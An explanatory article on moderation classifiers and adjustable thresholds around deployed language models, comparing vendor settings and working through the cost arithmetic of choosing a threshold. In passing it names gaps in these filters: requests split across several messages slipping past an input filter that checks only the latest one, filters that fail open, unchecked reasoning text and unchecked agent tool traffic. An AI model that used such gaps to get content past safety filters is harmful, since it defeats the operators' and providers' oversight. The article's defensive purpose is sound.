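# Moderation classifiers with adjustable thresholds around deployed language models

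## The parts of a filtered language model

A moderation classifier is a program that scores how harmful a text is. Companies that offer a language model to the public often run classifiers on what people type, what the model writes, or both. When the score reaches a set level, called the threshold, the system acts, usually by withholding the text. Many services let their business customers adjust the threshold.

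The provider is the company that serves the model, the operator is the business or developer that builds a product on it, and the user is the person who types the messages. The model that writes the answers is called the generator to distinguish it from the classifiers, many of which are also language models.

### One message, start to finish

Suppose the product helps people write crime novels, and a novelist asks for the scene in which a poisoner confesses. The request goes first to the input filter, a classifier that scores it before the generator has written anything. If the score stays below the threshold, the generator receives the request and writes a scene. The output filter then scores the scene, and if that score also stays below its threshold, the novelist gets to read it. (Plenty of products run only one of the two filters.)

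A flag occurs when a score reaches the threshold, whatever the system does next. The bluntest response is a hard block, which withholds the text and returns an error or a fixed message. In annotate mode, the classifier reports its result but blocks nothing. Other systems rewrite the flagged answer, or discard it and generate another.

Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes how this works in one commercial service, Azure OpenAI. When the filter flags a prompt, the service returns an HTTP 400 error to the operator's software. When it flags an answer, the service normally returns an empty one, with "content_filter" in the field that records why generation stopped. The operator decides what the novelist then sees, such as an apology, a blank box or a request to rephrase. If the operator streams answers, the service sends finished segments one by one until the filter detects something,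 so the novelist may already have read part of the answer before it stops.

When the filter is down or too slow, the request still completes, but without filtering, and the only sign is an error message in the results. An operator whose software doesn't check for that message won't know when this happens.

### How a text becomes a score

The traditional way to build a classifier is to have people label thousands of texts as safe or unsafe under a written policy, then train a model until its scores match their labels. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that such a classifier is never given the policy, only the labels, so changing the policy means retraining it. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes the classifier behind OpenAI's moderation service. It is a small GPT model whose last layer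 was replaced with eight small networks, each of which scores the text for one category: sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm, harassment, and the worst forms of the first three.

A language model can also do the job by answering a question. Shieldstral, a classifier from the French company Mistral, receives a text together with a yes/no question such as "Does this content promote violence?". Before a language model puts out a word, it computes a raw number for every candidate word. The technical report, *Shieldstral* (2026), uses just two of these numbers, the one for "yes" and the one for "no":

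score = exp(yes) / (exp(yes) + exp(no))

Raw numbers of 2 for "yes" and 1 for "no" give a score of 0.73. Equal numbers give 0.5, which is also the threshold in the report. An operator who cares about several kinds of harm asks several questions. The input can also include an instruction about how strict to be. The training data paired adversarial material with strict instructions and ordinary dialogue with lenient ones, so the operator may be able to shift the result by rewording the instruction instead of changing the threshold.

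A common way to combine scores from several categories is to take the highest, as Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) did in *Llama Guard* when they compared moderation services. A text that scores 0.6 for violence and 0.1 for everything else gets 0.6 overall. Adding a category can therefore raise the overall score but never lower it, so a filter with more categories is stricter at the same threshold.

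Automated moderation dates back to at least 1996, when a profanity filter at AOL kept residents of the English town of Scunthorpe from signing up because the town's name contains an obscene word (Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak, *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models*, 2026). Trained classifiers for online comments, such as Perspective API, came later. Markov and colleagues at OpenAI built a classifier that covered a wider range of harms. They trained it on the company's own traffic because models trained on public data did badly on that traffic. In December 2023 Meta published Llama Guard, a language model with 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned on about 10,500 labelled examples. Its developers, Inan and colleagues, believed it was the first to treat classifying the user's message and classifying the model's answer as separate tasks. They separated the two because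 users mostly ask for information and the model mostly supplies it, so one standard doesn't fit both.

Its descendants are still in use. In July 2026 Help Net Security's *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) called Llama Guard 3, from 2024, the most widely downloaded content-safety model, and *UniGuard* (2026), from October, describes both it and Qwen3Guard as widely used. Qwen (2025), Alibaba's model team, released Qwen3Guard in September 2025. Meta released Llama Guard 4 the same year, and NVIDIA released Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety in June 2026. Several newer open classifiers take the operator's own written policy as input, so a new rule needs no retraining: OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard (October 2025), Shieldstral (August 2026), and Musubi's PolicyLM. PolicyLM, which joined the model collection of the non-profit ROOST on 6 October 2026, returns a score between 0 and 1 for several categories at once.

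### Probability and severity

A classifier's score can be either the probability that a text belongs to a category or a rating of how severe the content is. Microsoft grades hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm as safe, low, medium or high, and the threshold is one of these grades. A filter set at medium blocks content graded medium or high and allows anything lower.

A text can be very likely to belong to a harmful category and still be low in severity, or the reverse. A bar fight in a novel is almost certainly violent, but mild. A passage about chemistry might have a one in five chance of being a working recipe for poison, and would be severe if it were. A probability threshold of 0.5 blocks the fight and allows the chemistry passage. A severity threshold at medium allows the fight, but whether it blocks the chemistry passage depends on how the classifier converted its uncertainty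 into a grade, which nobody can tell from the grade alone.

Markov and colleagues gave the most severe kinds of content their own categories, each with its own probability, to separate, for example, a call to kill everyone in a group from a claim that the group is dishonest. Even when a classifier outputs only labels, someone still has to choose a threshold. Qwen3Guard returns a label with three levels, so *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026) reports Qwen3Guard's results under both a strict and a loose reading to compare it with classifiers that only separate safe from unsafe.

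A score between 0 and 1 can look like a probability without being one. A classifier is well calibrated if its scores match real frequencies, so that about 30% of the texts that score 0.3 are harmful. A standard measure of miscalibration sorts texts into groups by score and averages the gap between the score and the true share of harmful texts. Across seven benchmarks, *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found an average gap of 9.5 percentage points for the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3, 13.8 for the largest Qwen3Guard and 25.8 for a small classifier from IBM's Granite Guardian family. The paper's own classifier had the smallest gap, at 8.8. These gaps are specific to the benchmarks, because a score that is well calibrated where harmful text is common will be too high where it is rare.

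The base rate, the share of all traffic that is harmful, is low in most products. Markov and colleagues found self-harm in 0.04% of the user prompts they sampled and hateful threats in 0.017%, while about 3.4% of a random sample of production traffic had an undesired label of any kind. A false positive is harmless content that the filter flags, and a miss is harmful content that it doesn't. When the base rate is low, even a small error rate on harmless text can produce more flags than all the harmful text does.

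### Filters and trained refusals

A language model without a filter will often still refuse harmful requests because its provider has trained it to. That training is part of the model's weights, while a filter is separate from the model. OpenAI describes its own products as having both layers, which can be hard for users to tell apart. A trained refusal is text the model generates, so it can address the request and suggest an alternative. The operator can influence these refusals with instructions but has no numerical threshold to adjust. A hard block comes from a classifier, which can't suggest an alternative, and the operator can often change how frequently blocks happen in a settings menu.

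Hu, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing Where and How to Moderate*, measured both layers on the same conversations. Trained annotators wrote 1,250 prompts about sex, hate, violence and self-harm, at every severity level from safe to high. The researchers sent these to GPT-4 and GPT-5.1 with external filtering switched off. Human raters judged every prompt and answer, counting medium and high severity as harmful.

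The published rates imply that Microsoft's classifier, set at medium, flagged 622 of the prompts, 41 of which were harmless, so at least 581 of the prompts were harmful. The unfiltered generators gave only 46 harmful answers, which means training alone prevented harmful answers to well over 500 harmful requests.

The same classifier did much worse on the answers. It flagged 120 of them, of which 16 were harmful and 104 were false positives, and it missed the other 30 harmful answers. Most of the flagged answers, at least 78, were acceptable replies to harmful prompts. The prompts were far more harmful than live traffic, so these proportions shouldn't be expected in a real product, but the experiment shows that a filter can block acceptable replies that the generator's training produced, as well as catch harmful ones that the training didn't prevent.

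### One generator behind two thresholds

Here are five answers the crime novelists' assistant might produce, with invented violence scores and the result for each under a hard block at two thresholds.

| Answer | Score | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two detectives compare alibis | 0.04 | shown | shown |
| A suspect shouts "I will kill you" | 0.35 | blocked | shown |
| A pathologist describes the wounds | 0.55 | blocked | shown |
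| A poisoner confesses, with a recipe that would work outside the novel | 0.60 | blocked | shown |
| The killer narrates the murder in full | 0.85 | blocked | blocked |

Both columns use the same generator with identical weights. With the threshold at 0.3, users can write mysteries in which the crime happens offstage. At 0.8, they can write most of a thriller, but the system may occasionally output a usable recipe for poison. To users, these are two different systems, and testing the generator without the classifier would not show how either one behaves.

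The operator presumably wants a third system, one that blocks only the recipe, but no threshold can provide it. The recipe scores higher than the pathologist and lower than the murder, so any threshold that blocks the recipe also blocks the murder. Part of the problem is that the score measures only violence, and whether violence is acceptable depends on what the product is for. Markov and colleagues noted that "I will kill you" counts as violence under their categories but may be fine in fiction. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) makes the same point about content that suits a cybersecurity research tool but would be harmful on a mental-health platform.

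Whoever sets the threshold partly decides what the system aims at. After the provider's training has determined what the generator tends to write, the threshold determines which outputs reach users. This is true even if the operator left the threshold at its default without thinking about it. The effect can also outlast a single answer, because writers stop asking for scenes that the filter always blocks, and developers may train later models on the answers that passed.

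The calculations from here on use the crime-fiction assistant, with numbers that are invented, like the scores above. It produces 100,000 answers a day. After the generator's training but before any filtering, 0.5% of these answers are harmful, which makes 500 harmful answers and 99,500 harmless ones a day. An answer counts as harmful if its text could do damage outside the story, as the recipe could, so a murder in the story is harmless, however bloody.

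Two measures from Hu and colleagues describe how such a product performs overall. Usefulness is the share of all turns (a turn is one user message and whatever the product returns) that end with a shown, harmless and relevant answer. Harmful Exposure is the share that end with a harmful answer shown to the user. With no filter, the assistant's Harmful Exposure is 0.5% and its Usefulness is 99.5%, or slightly less if some of the harmless scenes aren't what the writer asked for. A filter that can only block will lower Harmful Exposure if it catches anything harmful, but it can never raise Usefulness.

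## What the settings in commercial services do

Operators rarely need to build a classifier, because the companies that sell access to language models also supply filters. Google, Microsoft and Amazon let operators choose a level for each of several harm categories. OpenAI's free moderation service returns scores, and the operator decides how to use them. Similar-looking settings differ across services in what they measure, their defaults and which end of the scale is strict. Copying settings from one service to another can therefore produce a very different filter.

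### What each service looks for

Google offers its Gemini models through the Gemini API and Google Cloud, each with its own filter settings. The Google Cloud guide, *Safety and content filters*, lists four adjustable categories: hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit content and dangerous content. Dangerous content covers anything that promotes or enables access to harmful goods, services and activities. The Gemini API has the same four categories plus a fifth for jailbreaks, which Google's *Safety settings* defines as prompts designed to bypass safety filters.

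Neither list has a general category for violence, which suits the crime-fiction assistant. A killer's account of a murder needn't be hateful or sexual, and it doesn't help anyone obtain anything, so no category clearly covers it. A working recipe for poison falls under dangerous content. A threshold on that category might therefore block the recipe and allow the killer's account, which no threshold on violence could do.

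Guardrails is the filter in Bedrock, the service through which Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers language models. AWS's *Create your guardrail* lists six categories: hate, insults, sexual content, violence, misconduct and prompt attacks. AWS's *Block harmful words and conversations with content filters* defines violence as glorifying or threatening physical harm, and its definition of misconduct includes giving information about how to commit crimes. The suspect's shout of "I will kill you" could therefore count as violence, and the recipe as misconduct.

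Microsoft's violence category covers both the murder and the recipe, so the severity grade has to separate them. Microsoft grades fictional scenes that show violence without glorifying it as low severity, and instructions for a violent act as medium. Graphic depictions of death "at medium intensity" are also medium. With the threshold at medium, the filter should allow most of the murders in a novel and block the recipe. But a murder told in enough detail might also be graded medium, and the classifier has to recognize that the recipe in the confession is real.

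OpenAI's service has 13 categories: the eight that Markov and colleagues described, and five newer ones for threatening harassment, illicit advice, illicit advice involving violence, intent to self-harm and instructions for self-harm. Its violence category covers any depiction of death, violence or injury. OpenAI's example is a frame from a war film, which scores above 0.8 for violence. An operator who filtered out everything in that category would remove most of a crime novel, whereas the illicit-advice category is aimed at instructions, such as a recipe for something illegal.

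The categories aren't equally reliable. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports the area under the precision-recall curve for each one. This measures how well the scores rank harmful texts above harmless ones across all thresholds, and a perfect classifier gets 1. Sexual content gets 0.950 and violence 0.875. Illicit advice, the category that would catch the recipe, is in the weaker half at 0.747, and threatening harassment gets only 0.637. The figures depend partly on how common each kind of content was in the test data, so comparisons between categories are rough.

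A filter's accuracy can also depend on the language of the text. Microsoft trained and tested its text classifiers in eight languages: English, German, Japanese, Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese and Chinese. They also run on other languages, but their accuracy there is less certain. AWS sells two tiers of filter, Classic and Standard. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces tiers for content filters and denied topics* (2025), Standard supports up to 60 languages and handles typing errors better than Classic. To use Standard, the operator must let AWS send text to other regions for checking, which could be a problem for a business that has promised to keep its users' data in one country.

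### The same word for opposite settings

AWS names its levels after the strength of the filter. Microsoft names its levels after the severity that content must reach before the filter acts. Either choice makes sense alone, but together they give the word "High" two opposite meanings:

| Content the filter blocks | Amazon | Microsoft | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, medium and high | High | Low | Block most |
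| Medium and high | Medium | Medium | Block some |
| High only | Low | High | Block few |
| None | None | Off | Off |

The grades in the first column also differ in meaning, since Microsoft's estimate how severe the content is and Amazon's give the classifier's confidence that the text is harmful at all. Amazon's strictest setting, High, blocks even text that the classifier rates as harmful with only low confidence, according to AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*. Microsoft's High blocks only the worst content, such as terrorist propaganda and instructions for suicide.

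Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about which threshold is strictest. As of June 2026, its overview of guardrails (its name for sets of filter settings) labels the High threshold, which "flags only the most severe content", as "most restrictive" and Low, which flags everything from low severity upwards, as "least restrictive". These labels are backwards, since a filter that flags less content restricts less. Microsoft's older *Configure content filters*, from December 2025, correctly labels the setting that blocks low, medium and high severity as the "strictest".

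Microsoft's practical advice also contains this mistake. Under the heading "Start restrictive, then relax", it tells operators to begin with higher severity thresholds and adjust downward. An operator who did this would launch the crime-fiction assistant with the threshold at High, the most lenient level available without special approval, so instructions for violence graded medium would reach users. Lowering the threshold later to relax the filter would instead tighten it. The operator can rely on the description of which grades a setting blocks, because Microsoft's pages agree on that.

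Amazon's programming interface can cause similar but lesser confusion, because each filter has a strength and an action, and both can be set to "NONE". In AWS's *GuardrailContentFilterConfig*, an action of NONE is annotate mode, while a strength of NONE means no filtering takes place. A third setting disables the check altogether, and AWS then doesn't charge for it.

### Google's two scores

The Gemini API blocks on probability alone, while Google Cloud can also take severity into account. Google Cloud gives each answer a probability score and a severity score for each category, both between 0 and 1, and grades each score as negligible, low, medium or high. The operator chooses a threshold and one of two methods. The PROBABILITY method compares only the probability grade with the threshold. The SEVERITY method, which is the default, blocks the answer if either grade reaches the threshold.

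Google publishes an example of the data that comes back with a blocked answer. Here are its scores, with the effect of the strictest threshold, "low and above", under each method:

| Category | Probability | Severity | SEVERITY method | PROBABILITY method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous content | 0.95 (high) | 0.43 (medium) | blocks | blocks |
| Hate speech | 0.11 (negligible) | 0.28 (low) | blocks | allows |
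| Harassment | 0.11 (negligible) | 0.19 (negligible) | allows | allows |
| Sexually explicit | 0.23 (negligible) | 0.09 (negligible) | allows | allows |

One category is enough to block the whole answer. Dangerous content has a high probability here, so its filter blocks the answer at every threshold under both methods. If the operator had switched that filter off, the outcome would depend on the hate-speech filter. The classifier rates hate speech as very unlikely but its severity as low rather than negligible, so at "low and above" the SEVERITY method would block the answer and the PROBABILITY method would allow it. At "medium and above", both methods would allow it.

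At any given threshold, SEVERITY blocks everything that PROBABILITY blocks and sometimes more. Unlike Microsoft's filter, it can't be set to let mild content through, despite its name, because a high probability is enough to block an answer however mild it is.

In another of Google's examples, the filter blocks a milder text. The generator is instructed to be as mean as possible and to write five disrespectful things to say to the universe after stubbing a toe. With every category set to block at "low and above", the harassment filter blocks the answer, with a probability of 0.72 and a severity of 0.31, both graded medium. Google defines harassment as abuse that targets another individual, so blocking insults aimed at the universe is probably a false positive.

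The grades also seem to begin at different numbers on the two scales. In the two examples, a severity of 0.31 is medium, while a probability of 0.23 is still negligible. An operator writing rules based on the raw scores would need separate cut-offs for each scale.

Operators can choose the method only in software that calls Google Cloud directly. In the Google Cloud console, a web page for trying out prompts, the filter uses probability alone. Software uses the SEVERITY method by default, so an operator who tests "Block most" in the console and then deploys what looks like the same threshold in software gets a stricter filter than the one tested.

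### Defaults and fixed protections

Microsoft applies a medium filter by default, while Google's adjustable filters are off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models, on both the Gemini API and Google Cloud. Google attributes its default to "the model's inherent safety", meaning that the model's trained refusals should be enough for most products. The Google Cloud instructions still list "medium and above" as the default in one place, apparently left over from older models. Operators who relied on that default and then moved to a newer Gemini model may have lost the filter without changing a setting.

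By default, Microsoft sets all four of its harm categories to medium for both prompts and answers. Microsoft's December 2025 list of defaults shows that its optional filters for jailbreaks and for copyrighted text and code were on. The filters for personal information, for claims that the source documents don't support, and for malicious instructions hidden in documents were off. An assistant that reads users' files would need the filter for hidden instructions, and its operator had to know to switch it on.

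Whether an Amazon guardrail has default strengths depends on how the operator creates it. The programming interface has none, because AWS requires the operator to set strengths for prompts and answers. The web console fills them in. According to Turbot's *Control*, part of a third-party tool that compares cloud settings with a baseline, the console defaults to Medium for the five kinds of harmful content, High for prompt attacks, and the Classic tier. AWS could change these defaults at any time, so an operator should check them in the console.

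OpenAI's service has no threshold to set. It returns scores, plus a yes-or-no flag, based on cut-offs that OpenAI chose, for the whole text and for each category. An operator who wants a different threshold applies it to the scores. When an operator requests moderation results along with an answer from one of OpenAI's generators, OpenAI does not use the results to block anything, so the operator's software has to check them before showing the answer.

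| Service and date of documentation | What the level measures | Default | What the operator can't switch off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini API, October 2026 | Probability | Off from Gemini 2.5 on | Protection against core harms such as child endangerment |
| Google Cloud, July 2026 | Probability or severity, whichever is higher (probability alone in the console) | Off from Gemini 2.5 on | Filters for child sexual abuse material and sensitive personal information |
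| Microsoft Foundry, June 2026 | Severity | Medium | All four harm categories, without approval |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, July and August 2026 | Confidence that the text is harmful | None in the programming interface; Medium in the console, according to Turbot | None of the six categories |
| OpenAI moderation, November 2026 | Confidence that the text belongs to the category | No adjustable threshold | Not applicable, since it blocks nothing |

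Microsoft's fixed protection affects fiction more than Google's does. An ordinary customer can raise the violence threshold to High but no further, and Microsoft grades texts that plan shootings or bombings as high severity. The filter may therefore block a thriller scene in which villains plot a bombing, at any setting available to the operator. Google's fixed protections would affect few novels, although the filter for personal information could conceivably block a scene that includes a character's bank details.

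### Where the settings stop applying

An operator has to know which texts a setting covers before choosing a level, because this differs between services. Microsoft and Amazon let the operator set separate levels for prompts and answers. On the Gemini API, one level per category covers both, and the error code "safety" doesn't show which of the two was blocked. The sample error message is a request to modify the input, even though the answer may have been the problem. On Google Cloud, the adjustable filters score only the model's answers, so they can't stop a prompt from reaching the model.

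On Microsoft's service, an agent's guardrail replaces that of the model underneath. An agent is a system in which the model can use tools, such as a search engine or a database, as well as write answers. In Microsoft's example, a model has its violence threshold set to High, and an agent built on that model has its threshold set to Low. Only the agent's setting applies, so its guardrail flags violence of low severity or higher in the user's input and the final answer. Nothing checks the text that the agent sends to its tools or gets back from them, because its guardrail has no controls for those steps.

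In this example the agent ends up with the stricter filter, even though Microsoft's labels suggest the reverse. If the settings were swapped, the model's Low threshold would have no effect, and the agent would block only high-severity violence. An agent with no guardrail of its own inherits the model's, so assigning one later, even just to add a single tool check, replaces all the inherited settings. Agents can't use annotate mode, so an operator can't test a threshold on live agent traffic without blocking anything. Microsoft still classed agent guardrails as a preview in June 2026.

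A single request can also override the settings. On Microsoft's service, the operator's software can name a different guardrail in a header (a line of information sent with the request), and Microsoft applies that guardrail to the request. This is useful for a product with both a children's mode and an adult mode. Because of these overrides, the settings page alone doesn't show which filter a given conversation went through. Microsoft doesn't allow overrides for requests that include images and uses its default guardrail for them.

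In the chat format, Microsoft's input filter checks only the latest user message for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. If a novelist spreads a request over several messages, each one can pass, even though the filter would have blocked the same request in a single message.

When Azure OpenAI's filter is down, the service lets answers through unfiltered, which engineers call failing open. A failed check can look like a successful one because these answers arrive with the usual success code, 200, and the usual reason for stopping. According to Microsoft's documentation, the operator's software has to look for the code "content_filter_error" among the filter results. OpenAI's moderation results can also contain an error in place of scores, but the operator chooses whether to show the unchecked answer. OpenAI's sample code stops with an error when it finds one, so a business that copies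 it will withhold the answer.

OpenAI's scores can mislead in other ways. Several categories, including illicit advice, hate and sexual content involving minors, cover only text, so an image sent alone scores 0 in each of them. A photograph of a handwritten recipe for poison would therefore score 0 for illicit advice. The classifier can also flag a model's refusal if the refusal discusses the harmful request.

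Even at High strength, Bedrock's content filters skip reasoning content, the text some models write before their answer. A product that displays this reasoning therefore shows users text the filters have not checked.

The effect of a setting can also change when nobody has adjusted it. On Google Cloud, the adjustable filters have no separate version number and come with a particular version of the generator. Google doesn't update them for models it has already released, but it may do so for later ones. An operator's test results therefore hold as long as the product stays on one model. An upgrade can change both the generator and the classifier that scores its answers. If the number of flags then rises, the operator can't easily tell which of the two is responsible.

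OpenAI can change the classifier in its service while the generator stays the same. It plans to keep upgrading the classifier and warns that rules based on its scores may need recalibrating. After an upgrade, a threshold of 0.6 might let through texts that it used to stop, or the reverse. The upgrades have been slow so far. The information sheet OpenAI published in June 2026 describes a classifier from September 2024.

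### Who may loosen a filter

Amazon lets the operator set any category to None, and Google similarly lets the operator turn off its adjustable filters. On Google Cloud, the setting OFF returns no scores, while BLOCK_NONE returns scores without blocking anything. Google doesn't make BLOCK_NONE available to every customer, so some operators can turn the filter off but can't see what it would have flagged.

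Microsoft lets every customer set its harm filters to Low, Medium or High, but customers need approval to turn a filter off or put it in annotate mode. In December 2025, Microsoft accepted applications only from "managed customers", a status other customers could not obtain. The approval requirement was still in place in June 2026. A small crime fiction publisher that wants no violence filter may have to choose another service.

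Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, decides how strict the safeguards on its most capable model will be, whereas Microsoft lets operators choose a level. On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released the model in two forms, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which its *System Card* (2026) describes as configurations with identical weights. Fable is open to the general public and has extra safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. Mythos relaxes some of these for people and organisations that have applied for access and been vetted by Anthropic.

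Anthropic has two access programmes, one for life scientists and one for people who defend computer systems. The second did not yet include Mythos at launch. Scientists in the first get safeguards designed for professional research, while all other safeguards stay in place. At first, Anthropic offered Mythos only to a set of organisations in the United States.

According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, Fable's safeguards redirect certain requests to the company's less capable Opus models instead of simply refusing them. These include requests to test a system's security by breaking into it, to write code that exploits a weakness, and to help with life sciences research. Users may still ask Fable to find weaknesses in source code.

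Because Fable 5.1 is better at hacking than its predecessors, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin and accepted that its classifiers would block some harmless requests. It also made the classifiers more precise, and expects users of its coding product to see about 60% fewer interventions per session than under Fable 5's previous cybersecurity safeguards. Fable 5.1's safeguards are still more likely to intervene than Opus 5's. Both comparisons are Anthropic's own, and users can't adjust the safeguards to see how a different margin would affect them.

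Anthropic's test results give some idea of how much safeguards reduce performance. Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 have the same weights, but on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of coding tasks, Mythos scored 60.9% and Fable scored 55.8%. Anthropic ran Fable with its safeguards on, and when they intervened in a cybersecurity task, the older Claude Opus 4.8 finished the work. Some of the five-point gap may be chance.

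## Choosing a threshold

An operator who sets a threshold decides how many harmless answers to block for each harmful one the filter stops. If the score is calibrated, meaning that it equals the probability of harm, the best threshold depends only on how much worse it is to miss a harmful answer than to block a harmless one.

### From costs to a threshold

Take one answer that has probability p of being harmful. Write C_miss for the cost of a miss and C_FP for the cost of a false positive. Passing the answer has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, because the block is a mistake whenever the answer is harmless. Blocking is cheaper when

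p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_FP

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_miss)

The right-hand side is the threshold. Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so the operator needn't express either in money.

| How bad a miss is, compared with a false positive | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Equally bad | 0.5 |
| 5 times | 0.167 |
| 20 times | 0.048 |
| 100 times | 0.0099 |
| 1,000 times | 0.001 |

If allowing a harmful answer is 20 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, the threshold is 1/21, or about 4.8%, so the filter should block an answer that is 95% likely to be harmless.

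A threshold of 0.5 is right only when false positives and false negatives are equally bad. Researchers often use it anyway because they have no better option. *Safety Reconstructed* applies it to every classifier it compares, noting that tuning a threshold requires knowing what share of text is harmful, which is often unknown. In *Don't Walk the Line*, Ball and Haupt (2026) also use 0.5 and say they don't know what deployers value. This is reasonable for an experiment, but an operator can choose a better threshold by thinking about the product.

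The derivation assumes that correct decisions have no downside, which isn't quite true, since a correct block still leaves the writer without a scene. Ball and Haupt use a more general model in which passing and blocking each have some utility at every score, and the best threshold is the score where the two utilities are equal. They prove that if a higher score never makes passing better or blocking worse, the system's utility is lowest for content that scores at the threshold.

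A classifier that puts few answers near the threshold is more useful to the operator than one that puts many there, because expected loss is highest at the threshold. In the 20-to-1 case, a false positive counts as a loss of 1 and a miss as a loss of 20. The filter passes an answer with a 1% chance of being harmful, for an expected loss of 0.2, and blocks one with a 50% chance, for an expected loss of 0.5. At the threshold, the expected loss is 0.95 whether the filter passes the answer or blocks it.

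### What the base rate does to a filter

Suppose the crime-fiction assistant's operator can choose between two settings. The strict one catches 95% of harmful answers and wrongly blocks 3% of harmless ones. The loose one catches 70% and wrongly blocks 0.2%. With 500 harmful and 99,500 harmless answers a day, and assuming that every harmless answer is relevant, the results are:

| | No filter | Loose | Strict |
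|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers stopped | 0 | 350 | 475 |
| Harmless answers blocked | 0 | 199 | 2,985 |
| Share of blocks that are right | n/a | 64% | 14% |
| Harmful Exposure | 0.5% | 0.15% | 0.025% |
| Usefulness | 99.5% | 99.3% | 96.5% |

The strict filter wrongly blocks only 3 in 100 harmless answers, yet 86% of its blocks are mistakes because there are 199 harmless answers for every harmful one. If 5% of answers were harmful instead of 0.5%, the same filter would make 4,750 correct blocks and 2,850 wrong ones per 100,000 answers, so 62.5% of its blocks would be correct.

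Hu and colleagues saw a similar change when they moved from their test set to live traffic. In the test set, where about half the prompts were harmful, 22% of the turns that the output filter blocked had begun with a harmless prompt. When they replayed two days of production traffic (150,454 inputs), the filter blocked only 0.11% of turns, but about 81% of those had begun with a harmless prompt. The 81% figure is less certain because privacy rules kept people from reading the traffic, so an automatic grader labeled it. It also isn't exactly the share of mistaken blocks, since a harmless prompt can still lead to a harmful answer.

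Going from the loose threshold to the strict one stops 125 more harmful answers a day and blocks 2,786 more harmless ones, or about 22 harmless answers for each harmful one. An operator who chooses strict over loose is acting as if missing a harmful answer were at least 22 times as bad as blocking a harmless one. An operator who thinks it is only 20 times as bad should choose loose.

The scores lead to the same conclusion. The two settings disagree about 2,911 answers a day, of which 125, or 4.3%, are harmful. At a ratio of 20, the filter should block only answers that are more than 4.8% likely to be harmful, so on average these answers should pass. The operator can therefore choose between two settings without knowing the probability for each answer, as long as they know what share of the additional blocks would be right.

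### The trade inside a preset

Choosing a level from a vendor's menu, such as "medium", also implies a ratio of how many more harmless answers it is acceptable to block for each additional harmful one stopped, even if no one has stated it. The vendor couldn't state one ratio for all its customers, because it depends on the base rate of harmful answers. In a product where 5% of answers are harmful, going from loose to strict would stop 1,250 more harmful answers and block 2,660 more harmless ones. Choosing strict there implies a ratio of only about 2, compared with at least 22 for the crime-fiction assistant.

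In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, Microsoft's output filter, set to medium, stopped 16 harmful answers and 104 harmless ones. On that traffic, switching it on makes sense only if a miss is at least 6.5 times as bad as a false positive. But most of the 104 harmless answers were replies to harmful prompts, and an operator may mind losing those less than losing replies to ordinary customers.

Moving the threshold by one setting can greatly change how much is blocked. On the same conversations, the output filter blocked 1.8% of turns at High, 9.6% at Medium and 41% at Low. It isn't clear how many of the extra blocks were correct by a single standard, because the researchers changed the definition of "harmful" along with the threshold, counting even mild content as harmful at Low. That is a reasonable way to interpret a severity setting, since an operator who moves it may be changing both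 what counts as harmful and how many mistakes are acceptable.

A business can change this tradeoff without noticing. Suppose a newspaper prints something embarrassing that the crime-fiction assistant wrote, and a manager responds by switching the filter from loose to strict. The filter now blocks 22 more harmless scenes for each additional harmful one. The manager may believe only that the filter has become safer, without having considered whether 22 is too many.

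Choosing a classifier involves the same trade-off. *To Jev or Not?* (Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos, 2026) tested two commercial language models, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol, with the same definition of hate speech on the same 1,924 social media posts, 594 of them hateful. Luna caught 94% of the hateful posts, but only 49% of the posts it flagged were hateful. Sol caught 78%, and 64% of the posts it flagged were hateful. These rates imply that Luna caught about 95 more hateful posts than Sol and wrongly flagged about 320 more harmless ones. Sol had the better overall accuracy score, but Luna is the better choice if a miss is more than three or four times as bad as a false positive.

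Rewording the policy is a poor substitute for adjusting a threshold. Across 28 comparisons, Paschalides and colleagues found that adding a dataset's own definition of hate speech significantly improved agreement with its labels in 8 and worsened it in another 8. In one case, the definition changed 28% of a model's verdicts. An operator who edits the instructions to make a filter slightly stricter can't predict the direction or size of the change.

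### A ceiling in place of a price

Many operators couldn't say whether a miss is 10 or 50 times as bad as a false positive, but could say how many harmful answers they would tolerate. These operators can use a rule that Hu and colleagues propose, which is to set a ceiling on Harmful Exposure and choose the configuration with the highest Usefulness within that ceiling.

With a ceiling of 0.2%, both of the assistant's settings qualify, and loose is the better choice because it has the higher Usefulness. With a ceiling of 0.1%, only strict qualifies. With a ceiling of 0.02%, neither does, so the operator needs a better filter or generator before launching. Real systems can also fail to meet such ceilings. On the harm-heavy test set, even the safest filter placement that Hu and colleagues measured left Harmful Exposure at 0.96%.

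A ceiling on the rate of harmful answers that get through also means blocking some harmless ones, but the operator learns how many only after choosing the ceiling. Lowering it from 0.2% to 0.1% blocks 22 more harmless scenes for each additional harmful answer stopped, and it's worth calculating this ratio before promising anyone 0.1%.

The two rules can lead to different choices when traffic changes. Suppose the share of harmful answers doubles to 1%. Under the loose setting, Harmful Exposure rises to 0.3%, so an operator with a ceiling of 0.2% has to switch to strict. Switching now blocks about 11 more harmless answers for each additional harmful one it stops, fewer than before. An operator who considers one harmful answer as bad as 15 blocked harmless ones would now switch too, but one who considers it only as bad as 5 would keep the loose setting and let through twice as many harmful answers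 as before.

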